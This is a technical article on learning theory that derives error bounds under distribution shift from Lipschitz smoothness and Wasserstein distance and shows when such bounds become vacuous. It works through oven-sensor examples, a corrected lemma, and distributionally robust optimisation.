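# Error bounds under distribution shift from smoothness and distance, and when they become vacuous

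## Background: loss, distribution shift and what a guarantee must assume

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that training and test examples come from one fixed probability distribution. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) calls this assumption unrealistic for many applications. For instance, a spam filter trained on one mailbox is often used to sort another.

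An error bound under distribution shift is a theorem that limits how large a model's average error can be on the new data. One family of these bounds starts with the error on data like the training data and adds the product of a limit on how fast the functions involved can change and a distance between the old and new data. The sum can easily exceed the largest possible error, in which case the bound is vacuous because it holds but gives no information about the model's error.

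### A sensor, a predictor and two distributions

As an example, a resin hardens in an oven. A sensor gives a temperature reading x on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model uses x to predict what fraction of the resin will have hardened after an hour. The trained model is a function f from readings to predictions, called the predictor. The target function f* gives the correct fraction for each reading. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and the simplest choice here is the absolute error |f(x) − f*(x)|. It never exceeds 1, because f(x) and f*(x) both lie between 0 and 1.

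The expected loss is the average of this cost over readings, weighted by how often each reading occurs. That weighting is a probability distribution, and a shift problem has two of them. The training distribution P generated the training readings. The deployment distribution Q generates the readings on which the model will work, and a guarantee has to hold there. The in-distribution error ε is the expected loss on fresh readings from P:

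ε = E[ |f(x) − f*(x)| ], with x drawn from P.

The deployment error is the same average with x drawn from Q. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines such an expectation as the "true risk", for any loss with values from 0 to 1. In that literature, P is the "source" domain and Q is the "target" domain, which is unrelated to the target function.

Suppose that the training readings spread evenly from 0 to 5, that the correct fraction at reading x is x/10, and that the predictor follows this line up to 5 and then stays flat at 0.5. Its error on this training distribution, P, is zero. Now the oven runs hot, and readings spread evenly from 5 to 10. On this new distribution, Q, the loss at reading x is x/10 − 0.5, which averages 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale.

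The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. In this example P has support 0 to 5 and Q has support 5 to 10, which makes the problem hard. When the support of Q lies inside that of P, a guarantee is possible without assuming smoothness. Ben-David gives the simplest version, in which the deployment error is at most ε/C if P gives every input at least C times the probability that Q gives it. For example, if an oven produces no reading more than twice as often as before, the error at most doubles. But if Q includes an input that P never produces, C is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

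The argument also requires that the correct answer for a given input stay the same. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes. For example, the oven runs hotter, but a given reading still corresponds to the same hardened fraction. If the factory changes its resin, the correct fraction for a given reading changes, so f* is different. Measuring the inputs cannot detect this, because P and Q could be identical, with a distance of zero between them, even though every prediction has become wrong. Ben-David considers covariate shift a reasonable assumption for some tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, but warns that it may fail in others. In their basic form, the bounds built from smoothness and distance assume covariate shift.

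### How fast a function can change

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that the function shows anywhere. For a function g of a single reading, it is the smallest number L for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for every pair of readings x and x′.

If g has a derivative everywhere, L is its steepest slope, up or down. The line g(x) = x/10 has slope 0.1 everywhere, so L = 0.1.

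A resin that hardens suddenly at a critical temperature would follow a curve more like the sigmoid g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−8(x − 5))). The standard sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has slope s(z)(1 − s(z)), which peaks at 1/4 where s(z) = 1/2. The factor 8 multiplies the slope by 8, so L = 2. Both curves climb from about 0 to about 1 across the scale, but the sigmoid's constant is twenty times larger because nearly all of its rise (from 0.02 to 0.98) happens between readings 4.5 and 5.5. The constant depends only on the steepest part of the curve, so it stays at 2 even if the oven never operates near 5. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

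The predictor and the target function each have a constant. The predictor is a known function, so one could in principle compute its constant from the model's weights, but the target's constant is an assumption about the world.

### How far apart two distributions are

If P and Q are two piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance W1 is the least distance the earth must travel, on average, to turn P into Q. A transport plan pairs readings x from P with readings x′ from Q, so that x follows P and x′ follows Q. W1 is the smallest average of |x − x′| that any plan achieves.

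Suppose the oven shows only four readings, 1 to 4. Under P, readings 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under Q, readings 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) proves that, on a line, we get the smallest total of mass times distance by taking the mass in order from left to right and sending it to the leftmost place that still has room. The 0.5 at reading 1 splits, with 0.2 going to 2 (adding 0.2 × 1 = 0.2) and 0.3 going to 3 (adding 0.3 × 2 = 0.6). The 0.3 at reading 2 goes to 4 (adding 0.6), and so does the 0.2 at reading 3 (adding 0.2). The total is W1 = 1.6.

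We can also compute the same number from the cumulative probabilities, meaning the share of mass at or below each reading. In one dimension, W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves (*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, 2025).

| Reading | P | Q | P, cumulative | Q, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
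| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The readings are one unit apart, so the area is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6 again. This also equals the difference between the averages (3.3 − 1.7), but only because all the mass moves to the right. If P puts all its mass at 5 while Q puts half at 4 and half at 6, the averages are equal but W1 is 1.

W1 is measured in the sensor's units. Recording the same temperatures on a scale from 0 to 100 would multiply every distance by ten and divide every slope by ten, so the product of a slope and a distance would not change. W1 also stays small when the supports are disjoint but close. If all the mass moves from 5 to 5.1, W1 is 0.1, but the probability ratio C is zero and a distance based on overlap, such as the Hellinger distance, is at its maximum.

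### When a bound is vacuous

Let B be the largest value that the loss can take. A bound is vacuous if it is at least B. In the oven example, B = 1, so a bound of 1.3 on the deployment error is vacuous because we knew before training any model that the error could not exceed 1. The informative radius of a bound is the largest shift distance at which the bound is not vacuous.

A bound below B can still be weak. A model that ignores the sensor and always answers 0.5 has an absolute error of at most 0.5 on every distribution. A bound of 0.7 for a trained predictor is below B, so it is not vacuous, but it is weaker than the guarantee for this constant model.

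### Why data from P are not enough

Either of two functions, g or h, could describe the fraction of the resin that has hardened. Under g, the fraction is x/10 at every reading x. Under h, it is x/10 up to reading 5 and 1 − x/10 above it, because the resin starts to break down in the heat. All training readings lie between 0 and 5, where g and h are equal, so the training data are the same whichever function is true, and so is any held-out test set drawn from P. Any training procedure therefore returns the same predictor f in both cases.

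Above 5 the candidates separate, and at reading x the gap between them is 0.2(x − 5). By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − g(x)| + |f(x) − h(x)| ≥ |g(x) − h(x)|,

so f must have a loss of at least half the gap under one of the two. Averaged over readings spread evenly from 5 to 10, half the gap is 0.25. For every predictor, then, however much data went into it, one of these two truths produces a deployment error of 0.25 or more. The flat predictor from the earlier example has an error of exactly 0.25 under both, so no other predictor has a better worst case against this pair.

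Both g and h have a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1. Without a limit on the slope, the truth could jump to 1 or drop to 0 immediately above reading 5, so half the gap would be 0.5 everywhere in deployment. The constant answer has the same error, so the training data would not improve the guarantee there.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, made the same argument with real networks. They compared the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which closely matches it around zero. The root-mean-square difference between the two is 0.0016 on the training window from −π to π, but about 230 on the range from π to 3π. A network trained on sine values in the window had a relative error of 0.3% there and 155.9% outside. The same architecture, given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both regions. But when the polynomial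 was treated as the true function, this second network's error outside the window was 99.8%. It extrapolated the sine well because its designers had built in the assumption that the function was periodic, which is true of the sine but not of the polynomial.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably model selection can choose between two candidates using only data from the window. Suppose the candidates differ by ε_W (root mean square) on the window, and the n measurements carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then for any such selection rule, including cross-validation, there is a candidate that the rule correctly identifies with probability at most Φ(√n · ε_W / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε_W = 0.0016, σ = 0.05 and 100 measurements, this ceiling is 56%. With 10,000 measurements it rises to about 95%, so a rule can eventually distinguish the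 sine from its polynomial given enough data. For g and h, which agree exactly on the window, ε_W is zero and the ceiling stays at 50% for every n.

This obstacle differs from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that learning is impossible when every conceivable function is equally likely to be the truth. Those theorems no longer apply once the class of functions is restricted. The argument from g and h needs only two well-behaved functions, so it holds under any restriction that keeps both.

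Collecting inputs from Q without their correct answers is not enough, in general, to guarantee low deployment error. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved this for problems with yes-or-no answers under covariate shift. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, it covers a wide range of predictor classes and holds even when some predictor in the class does well on both distributions. There are choices of P and Q such that, for every learner and every sample size, some target function leads to a deployment error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

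A wide training distribution is not enough either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, show this for any class of at least three yes-or-no functions on a countably infinite set of inputs. A training distribution can cover infinitely many of these inputs and still miss those on which two candidate functions differ. Then, for every learner and every sample size, some target function keeps the error above a fixed level with probability at least one half. The training support needs to include inputs that reveal the distinctions on which the evaluation depends.

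A guarantee outside the support of P thus needs an assumption that ties the unseen region to the seen one, and smoothness alone is not enough. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) contains a construction that shows this even for a single held-out input. It adds to a network a bump whose value and slope are zero at every training input, scaled by a quantity that depends on the weights. The altered network goes through the same training steps, with the same losses, but its prediction at the held-out input changes by a different amount. If the original network has derivatives of every order, so does the altered one. The assumption must therefore set a numerical limit on how sharply the function can bend or climb.

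Stronger assumptions can extend guarantees well beyond small shifts. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives such guarantees for holomorphic functions, whose values on a small region determine them everywhere. The rates depend on the degree of regularity and on the support of the test distribution, and the estimators need an estimate of that support in advance.

A known Lipschitz constant L is a much weaker assumption, and it gives a weaker guarantee. If the hardened fraction is known to be 0.5 at reading 5 and L = 0.1, the true fraction at reading 6 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At reading 10 it can be anything from 0 to 1.

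## Deriving the basic bound: in-distribution error plus slope times distance

### The bound at one input

Suppose we want to limit the predictor's error at a deployment reading x, and we know its error at a training reading x′. We can get from f(x) to f*(x) in three steps, by way of f(x′) and f*(x′). By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f*(x′)| + |f*(x′) − f*(x)|.

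The middle term is the error at x′. Each of the other two terms is the change in a single function between x and x′, so the Lipschitz constants limit them to L_f · |x − x′| and L_f* · |x − x′|. If we write e(x) for the error |f(x) − f*(x)|, the result is

e(x) ≤ e(x′) + (L_f + L_f*) · |x − x′|.

This step needs covariate shift, because it uses the same f* for training and deployment.

In the oven example, where the target is x/10 and the predictor stays flat above 5, both constants are 0.1 and the error at reading 5 is zero. The bound at reading 6 is therefore 0.2, while the actual error is 0.1. The bound is twice the actual error because it allows for a predictor that moves away from the target at its full slope of 0.1, but this predictor is flat above 5.

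### Averaging over a transport plan

A guarantee for Q must bound the average error over all deployment readings. We usually know only ε, the average error over all of P, so comparing each deployment reading with its nearest training reading isn't enough, because the predictor may be unusually bad on those nearest readings.

A transport plan avoids this problem because it uses every part of P in the right proportion. Draw pairs (x′, x) from a plan, so that x′ follows P and x follows Q. The inequality above holds for every pair, so it also holds on average:

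E[e(x)] ≤ E[e(x′)] + (L_f + L_f*) · E[|x − x′|].

The left side depends only on x, which follows Q, so it is the deployment error. The first term on the right depends only on x′, so it equals ε. The last average is the distance that the plan moves the mass. Any plan gives a valid bound, and the plan with the least average distance gives the lowest one:

error on Q ≤ ε + (L_f + L_f*) · W1(P, Q).

This is the basic bound. The same argument works for inputs with many coordinates, provided that the Lipschitz constants and W1 use the same distance between inputs.

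In the oven example, P is spread evenly from 0 to 5 and Q from 5 to 10, so W1 is 5. The basic bound is 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is vacuous, although the actual error is only 0.25. Comparison with the nearest reading gives a tighter bound here. The predictor has no error anywhere on P, so we can compare every deployment reading with reading 5. The average distance is then 2.5, which gives a bound of 0.5. The basic bound is higher because W1 measures the distance for moving all of P onto Q, but it requires only the average error on P.

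### The same bound by duality

By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, W1(P, Q) also equals the largest difference between a function's average under Q and its average under P, taken over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

We can check this on the earlier examples. For the four readings with W1 = 1.6, the averages of g(x) = x under P and Q differ by 1.6. When the mass at 5 split equally between 4 and 6, W1 was 1, and g(x) = |x − 5| averages 0 under P and 1 under Q.

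The basic bound follows in two lines. The inequality at one input means that the error e, seen as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_f + L_f*. Dividing e by that sum gives a function with a constant of at most 1, whose average can rise by at most W1 between P and Q. Multiplying back gives

error on Q − ε ≤ (L_f + L_f*) · W1(P, Q).

Only the steepness of the error function e matters in this proof. If the predictor is always too high by 0.02, then e is flat and the error is 0.02 on every Q, however steep f and f* are. We bound the steepness of e by L_f + L_f* because we do not know f* well enough to compute e itself.

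Other losses change only the constant. For squared error, the constant is at most 2(L_f + L_f*) when predictions and answers lie between 0 and 1, because squaring two numbers in that range at most doubles the difference between them.

### A worked example and the informative radius

Let the target be the earlier sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−8(x − 5))), with L_f* = 2. The trained predictor is slightly too steep, with 12 in place of 8, so L_f = 3. If the training readings spread evenly from about 3.6 to 6.4, the in-distribution error ε is about 0.02. Now the readings drift, and W1 is 0.1, one hundredth of the sensor's scale. The basic bound gives

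0.02 + (3 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.52.

This is below B = 1, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is already weaker than the guarantee for a model that always answers 0.5, whose error is at most 0.5.

To find the distance at which the bound becomes vacuous, set it equal to B and solve for W1. The informative radius is

(B − ε) / (L_f + L_f*),

which here is 0.98 / 5 = 0.196. Once the readings move by an average of 0.196 on a scale of 0 to 10, the bound tells us nothing. A perfect predictor with the same slope would hardly help, since ε = 0 gives a radius of 0.2. Halving both slopes would double the radius to 0.392.

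The true error in this example is far below 0.52, since the two curves never differ by more than 0.09. They rise together, so the steepest slope of e is 3 − 2 = 1, and using this constant would give a bound of 0.12. But to use it we would have to know the shape of the target. If we know only that the target's slope is at most 2, we must allow for a target that falls where the predictor rises, and then the two slopes add.

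The bound also treats every unit of distance alike. A W1 of 0.1 might mean that every reading moves by 0.1, or that 2% of the readings move by 5 and the rest don't move. In the second case the error can rise by at most 0.02, because the loss on each reading is at most 1, but the basic bound still adds 0.5. We can partly tighten the bound by capping each pair's contribution, (L_f + L_f*) · |x − x′|, at B. The capped bound is never looser, but to compute it we need to know how the mass moves as well as the average distance.

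### Why the target must be smooth too

The bound needs L_f*, even though we can examine the predictor but not the target. For example, let inputs run from 0 to 1, let the target equal the input, and let the predictor always output 0. The training distribution puts 1% of its mass at 1 and the rest at 0. The predictor is right at 0 and wrong by 1 at 1, so ε = 0.01. In deployment all inputs equal 1, so the error is 1, but the bound without L_f* would still be 0.01 because the predictor's slope is 0.

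The predictor is as smooth as a function can be, with L_f = 0. A bound that used only its constant would promise an error of 0.01 at any distance. The basic bound includes the target's constant of 1. Moving 99% of the mass from 0 to 1 gives W1 = 0.99, and the bound is

0.01 + (0 + 1) × 0.99 = 1,

which is exactly the true error. No tests of the predictor's stability would have revealed the problem, because its output never changes.

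Training can therefore improve only one of the two constants. In *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on how fast a transformer's internal state changes as it passes through the network. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, an optimally trained model's outputs on two examples differ by at most one factor times the difference in inputs plus another factor times the difference in correct outputs. A heavier penalty lowers both factors, which makes the predictor less sensitive, but it cannot make the correct answers change more slowly.

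### Two published versions of the proof

Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, keep both constants. In their method, LEON, a language model proposes treatments for a patient, and a separately trained "surrogate" model predicts how well each would work. LEON limits the Wasserstein distance between the proposed treatments and treatments on record. To justify this limit, the researchers prove by coupling that the surrogate's average error on a set of test inputs is at most

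ε + (K + K_f̂) · W1,

where K is the constant of the true outcome function and K_f̂ that of the surrogate. Here ε is the error on the training set and W1 is the distance between the two finite sets of inputs, so the inequality needs no extra term for sampling error. They also remark that the constants need to hold only on a set that contains the training and test inputs, which can make them much smaller than the global ones.

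The theorem is correct but too narrow for LEON. Its only input is the treatment, whereas the surrogate also uses the patient's characteristics, which LEON's distance leaves out. In the task of choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, for example, the surrogate was trained only on White patients and then scored doses for other patients. To apply the theorem to a new patient, ε must be the surrogate's average error for that same patient over the recorded doses, which cannot be calculated from other patients' data.

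Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound without the target's constant. They allow the correct label Y to be random, and they assume covariate shift. Their loss ℓ changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of change in the prediction. They then define the expected loss at a given input,

r(x) = E[ ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x ],

and their Lemma 3.8 claims that r has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_ℓ · L_f. If that were true, the error on Q would be at most ε + L_ℓ · L_f · W1, and one could compute the whole guarantee without knowing anything about the target.

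The proof starts by writing the difference r(x) − r(x′) as

E[ ℓ(f(x), Y) − ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x ].

The mistake is that both losses in this expression use labels from input x, while r(x′) is an average over labels from input x′. Covariate shift does not justify using labels from x in place of labels from x′. It means only that the labels at x have the same distribution in training and deployment, and that distribution can differ from the one at x′.

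The constant predictor above is a counterexample to the lemma. Take the absolute error, capped at 1, as the loss. Then L_ℓ = 1, L_f = 0 and covariate shift holds, so the lemma's assumptions are met. The lemma therefore bounds the error on Q by 0.01, but the true error is 1.

To repair the proof, add and subtract the expected loss of the prediction f(x′) on labels from x. The difference r(x) − r(x′) then splits into two parts:

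- the change in prediction with the labels fixed, E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x] − E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x];
- the change in labels with the prediction fixed, E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x] − E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x′].

The original argument correctly limits the change in prediction to L_ℓ · L_f · |x − x′|. The change in labels needs a new assumption. Suppose that the Wasserstein distance between the label distributions at x and x′ is at most L_Y · |x − x′|, and that the loss changes by at most M per unit of change in the label. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the change in labels then contributes at most M · L_Y · |x − x′|, and the correct constant for r is

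L_ℓ · L_f + M · L_Y.

For the absolute error, L_ℓ and M are both 1. If the labels contain no noise, L_Y is the target's constant L_f*, and the sum is L_f + L_f* again.

One can also keep the constant L_ℓ · L_f by assuming a different kind of shift, in which each input moves but keeps its label, as when someone blurs a photograph of a cat. The proof is then valid because the labels stay fixed. In the counterexample, the 99% of inputs that move from 0 to 1 would keep the label 0, and the error would stay at 0.01. Gokavarapu and colleagues define a risk of this kind elsewhere in the paper, but it measures robustness to perturbations, so a bound on it is not a guarantee for covariate shift.

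### Earlier bounds and the best joint error

Bounds of this general form are older than the Wasserstein version. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied binary classifiers and allowed the correct answers to differ between P and Q. Their simplest bound adds three terms: the in-distribution error, twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs, and the average disagreement between the two sets of correct answers. Like other distances based on overlap, the second term reaches its maximum whenever the supports are disjoint. That maximum is 2, and an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is then vacuous.

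Their main bound compares only what the available classifiers can distinguish. Take two classifiers from the class under consideration, and measure how often they disagree on P and how often on Q. Let D be the largest gap between these two rates for any pair in the class. Then, leaving aside a term for finite samples,

error on Q ≤ ε + D + λ.

The joint-error term λ is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any classifier in the class achieves. The proof compares f with h*, the classifier that achieves this sum. On Q, the error of f is at most the error of h* plus the disagreement between f and h*. That disagreement is at most D larger on Q than on P, and on P it is at most ε plus the error of h*. The errors of h* on P and Q add up to λ, so the error of f on Q is at most ε + D + λ.

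Computing λ requires labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues interpret λ as a measure of whether adaptation is possible. If λ is large, no classifier in the class has low error on both distributions, and training on P alone is unlikely to produce a classifier with low error on Q.

Later work extended the theory to other losses and distances. *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) credits Mansour and colleagues (2009) with a version for any bounded, symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, then used the Wasserstein distance. Their bound is ε + W1 + λ, plus a term for finite samples. It has no explicit slope because they assume that the loss has a norm of at most 1 in the space of functions defined by a kernel, a function that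 scores how similar two inputs are. They also use the kernel to measure the distance between inputs. The norm limits how much a function in that space can change per unit of this distance, so it acts as a Lipschitz constant. If the norm is as large as M, the W1 term is multiplied by M.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, made the slope explicit. If every predictor in a class has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, they prove by duality that

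error on Q ≤ ε + 2K · W1(P, Q) + λ.

The factor is 2K because both f and the intermediate function h* belong to the class. The target need not be smooth, but λ can be large if it isn't. The constant predictor shows the trade-off between K and λ. If the class contains only constant functions, K is 0. The one with the lowest combined error always outputs 1, with an error of 0.99 on P and 0 on Q, so λ = 0.99. The bound is then 0.01 + 0 + 0.99 = 1, which equals the true error. If the class instead contains every function with a slope of at most 1, it includes the target, so λ is 0, but the bound rises to 0.01 + 2 × 0.99 = 1.99. The basic bound avoids this excess because it uses the predictor's own constant, 0, instead of K.

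Shen and colleagues also used the theory to design a training method. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and training reduces the Wasserstein distance between the features of P and Q while keeping the error on P low. On twelve tasks that transfer a sentiment classifier from one type of Amazon product review to another, average accuracy rose from 77.8% without adaptation to 82.4% with it. These accuracies were measured on labelled test reviews, not calculated from the bound, whose λ remains unknown.

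Matching features can make λ worse. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample in which the features match and the error on P is small, but the error on Q is not. The same thing can happen with the oven. Suppose a feature map leaves readings up to 5 alone and subtracts 5 from every higher reading. The features then have the same distribution in training and deployment, so the W1 distance between them is zero. A predictor that outputs one tenth of the feature has no error on P. But at reading 8 the feature is 3, so it predicts 0.3 instead of 0.8. Its error is 0.5 everywhere in deployment, twice that of the flat predictor on the raw readings. For any function of this feature, the errors on P and Q total at least 0.5, so λ has risen from 0 to 0.5. Covariate shift no longer holds, because the same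 feature value now has two different correct answers.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that without labels from Q, even under covariate shift, no algorithm can guarantee success in general unless P and Q are close and some classifier in the class has low error on both. The basic bound also requires W1 to be small, but it replaces the second condition with a limit on the target's slope.

The same paper examines reweighting, a common remedy that gives more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Two tasks can look identical in all the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, the number of examples required can grow without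 limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often much cheaper to collect.

### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

The basic bound depends on Q only through its distance from P. It therefore holds at once for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, the set of all Q with W1(P, Q) of at most some radius ρ:

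largest error on any Q in the ball ≤ ε + (L_f + L_f*) · ρ.

The 0.52 in the worked example therefore bounds the error under the most harmful drift of size 0.1, even for targets less favourable than the true one. A typical drift may do much less damage. Under the two sigmoids, moving a reading from 5 to 5.1 raises its error from 0 to about 0.08, but moving one from 2 to 2.1 leaves its error near zero because both curves are nearly flat there.

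Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose worst average loss over a ball of distributions around the training data is lowest, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data itself. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most of the existing guarantees for DRO let the ball's radius shrink to zero as the training set grows. Those guarantees address overfitting but do not cover a shift that stays the same size as more data is collected. Others allow a fixed radius, but they bound the worst loss in the ball rather than the loss on the particular Q that occurs.

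Li and colleagues bound the loss on that particular Q. Let J_P and J_Q be the lowest expected losses that any available decision achieves under P and under Q. For ordinary training they prove that, with high probability,

loss on Q − J_Q ≤ L · W1(P, Q) + (J_P − J_Q) + sampling error.

Adding J_Q to both sides gives the basic bound again, with J_P plus the sampling error in place of ε. L is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of a whole data point. If a data point is an input and its label, W1 must measure how far the pairs move. The target no longer needs a Lipschitz constant, because a sudden change in the correct answer makes the distance larger. But to know the distance, we then need labels from Q or an assumption about them.

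They also show that the shift term cannot be smaller in general. In their example, the model is a number c between 0 and 1, and its loss on a data point z is |1 − c·z|. All training data equal 1, so ordinary training chooses c = 1 and has zero training loss. The deployment loss then equals L · W1, with L = 1, for every deployment distribution. For instance, if all deployment data equal 3, the distance and the loss are both 2.

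DRO with radius r replaces W1 in this bound with the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball, which is zero if the ball contains Q, but it adds a penalty that grows with r. This does not improve the bound in the example with z. For any radius below 1, DRO also chooses c = 1, and the shift term and penalty add up to the larger of r and W1.

A newer method, robust satisficing, reduces the slope instead. The user accepts some extra loss t on the training data, and the method minimises the rate k at which the loss can grow with distance from those data. The shift term changes from L · W1 to k · W1, where k is at most L, and the bound gains a penalty of t. With t = 0.6 in the example, the method gives c = 0.4 and k = 0.4.

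| All deployment data equal | Distance | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, robust satisficing | Bound, robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Robust satisficing is worse when nothing shifts, but its bound is lower than that of ordinary training once the distance exceeds 1.

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DRO has the better bound when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the user can set the radius to that size. Robust satisficing has the better bound when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. Neither method always improves on ordinary training. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* proves that, under some conditions, minimising the average training loss over several source distributions achieves a nearly optimal error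 rate on a new one, without any estimate of the distance. This may explain why specialised algorithms failed to beat ordinary training on DomainBed, a benchmark for generalisation to new distributions.

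## What the in-distribution error term contributes

### The floor of the bound

If the distribution does not shift, W1 is zero and the basic bound equals ε. A shift can only raise the bound, so ε is its lowest possible value. The slope term (L_f + L_f*) · W1 does not contain ε, so the bound grows just as fast with distance for a more accurate predictor with the same slope.

The informative radius (B − ε) / (L_f + L_f*) therefore never exceeds B / (L_f + L_f*), however small training makes ε. For the two sigmoids this limit is 0.2, only slightly above the actual radius of 0.196. If extra training made the predictor steeper, raising L_f from 3 to 4, the radius would fall below 0.167.

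A better proof could not remove this limit. Suppose every training reading is 5, where the predictor and the target both equal 0.5. Above 5, the target rises by 0.1 per unit and the predictor falls by 0.1 per unit. Then ε is zero. If every deployment reading is 5 + t, W1 is t and the error is 0.2t, which equals the bound. At a reading of 10, the error reaches its maximum of 1 and the distance is 5, which equals B / (L_f + L_f*).

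*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves in general that if the loss is convex with Lipschitz constant L, and inputs can lie anywhere in space, the largest expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is exactly ε + L · ρ. The proof moves a small share q of the training mass a distance ρ/q in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and lets q shrink towards zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) drops the convexity condition for losses that keep rising at their steepest rate over arbitrarily long distances. A loss with a maximum of B cannot keep rising like this, so its worst case may be lower than ε + L · ρ, although it is not lower in the example with all readings at 5.

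### When the error is exactly zero

From here on, L is the Lipschitz constant of the error function e itself, which is at most L_f + L_f*. Since e is continuous and never negative, its average under P can be zero only if e is zero at every point in the support of P. We can then compare each deployment input with the nearest point of that support, which gives

error on Q ≤ L · (average distance from Q to the support of P).

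Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Support Alignment* that this average is also the solution to an optimal transport problem. It is the minimum average distance that the mass of Q must move to reach the support of P, when any point there may receive any amount. W1 also requires the mass to end up distributed exactly as P. If Q only reweights inputs inside the support, the distance to the support is zero, but W1 can be large.

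The oven shows the difference. Let the training readings spread evenly from 0 to 5, with L = 0.2 and ε = 0.

| Deployment readings | W1 | Basic bound | Distance to support | Bound from support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| All at 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly from 5 to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

In the second row the basic bound allows an error of 0.5 at a reading where we know that the predictor is right.

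A finite test can show that ε is small but not that it is exactly zero, and a small average error guarantees much less than an average error of zero.

### How tall a spike a small average can hide

Suppose the error is h at some input x0. It can't fall faster than L per unit of distance, so at any other input x it is at least h − L · |x − x0|. The graph of this lower bound is a cone with its tip above x0 and a base of radius h/L.

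With d input coordinates, the base is a d-dimensional ball of volume c_d · (h/L)^d, where c_d is the volume of the ball of radius 1. The volume under a cone is its base times its height, divided by d + 1. (For an ordinary cone, d = 2 and we divide by 3.) If P has density p over the whole base, the cone alone contributes

p · c_d · h^(d+1) / ((d+1) · L^d)

to the average error. This can't exceed ε, and solving for h gives the tallest possible spike:

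h = ((d+1) · ε · L^d / (p · c_d))^(1/(d+1)).

If L = 1 and P is uniform on a ball of volume one, then p = 1. In one dimension, c_d is 2, and ε = 0.01 gives h = √0.01 = 0.10. In ten dimensions, c_d is about 2.55, and the same ε gives h = (0.11/2.55)^(1/11) ≈ 0.75.

| Dimensions | Tallest spike, ε = 0.01 | Tallest spike, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
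| 10 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 17 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

Each of these spikes fits inside the ball if its tip is at the centre. If the tip is near the edge, part of the spike lies outside the support, where it adds nothing to ε, so the spike can be taller. In one dimension, a spike with its tip at the edge can reach 0.14.

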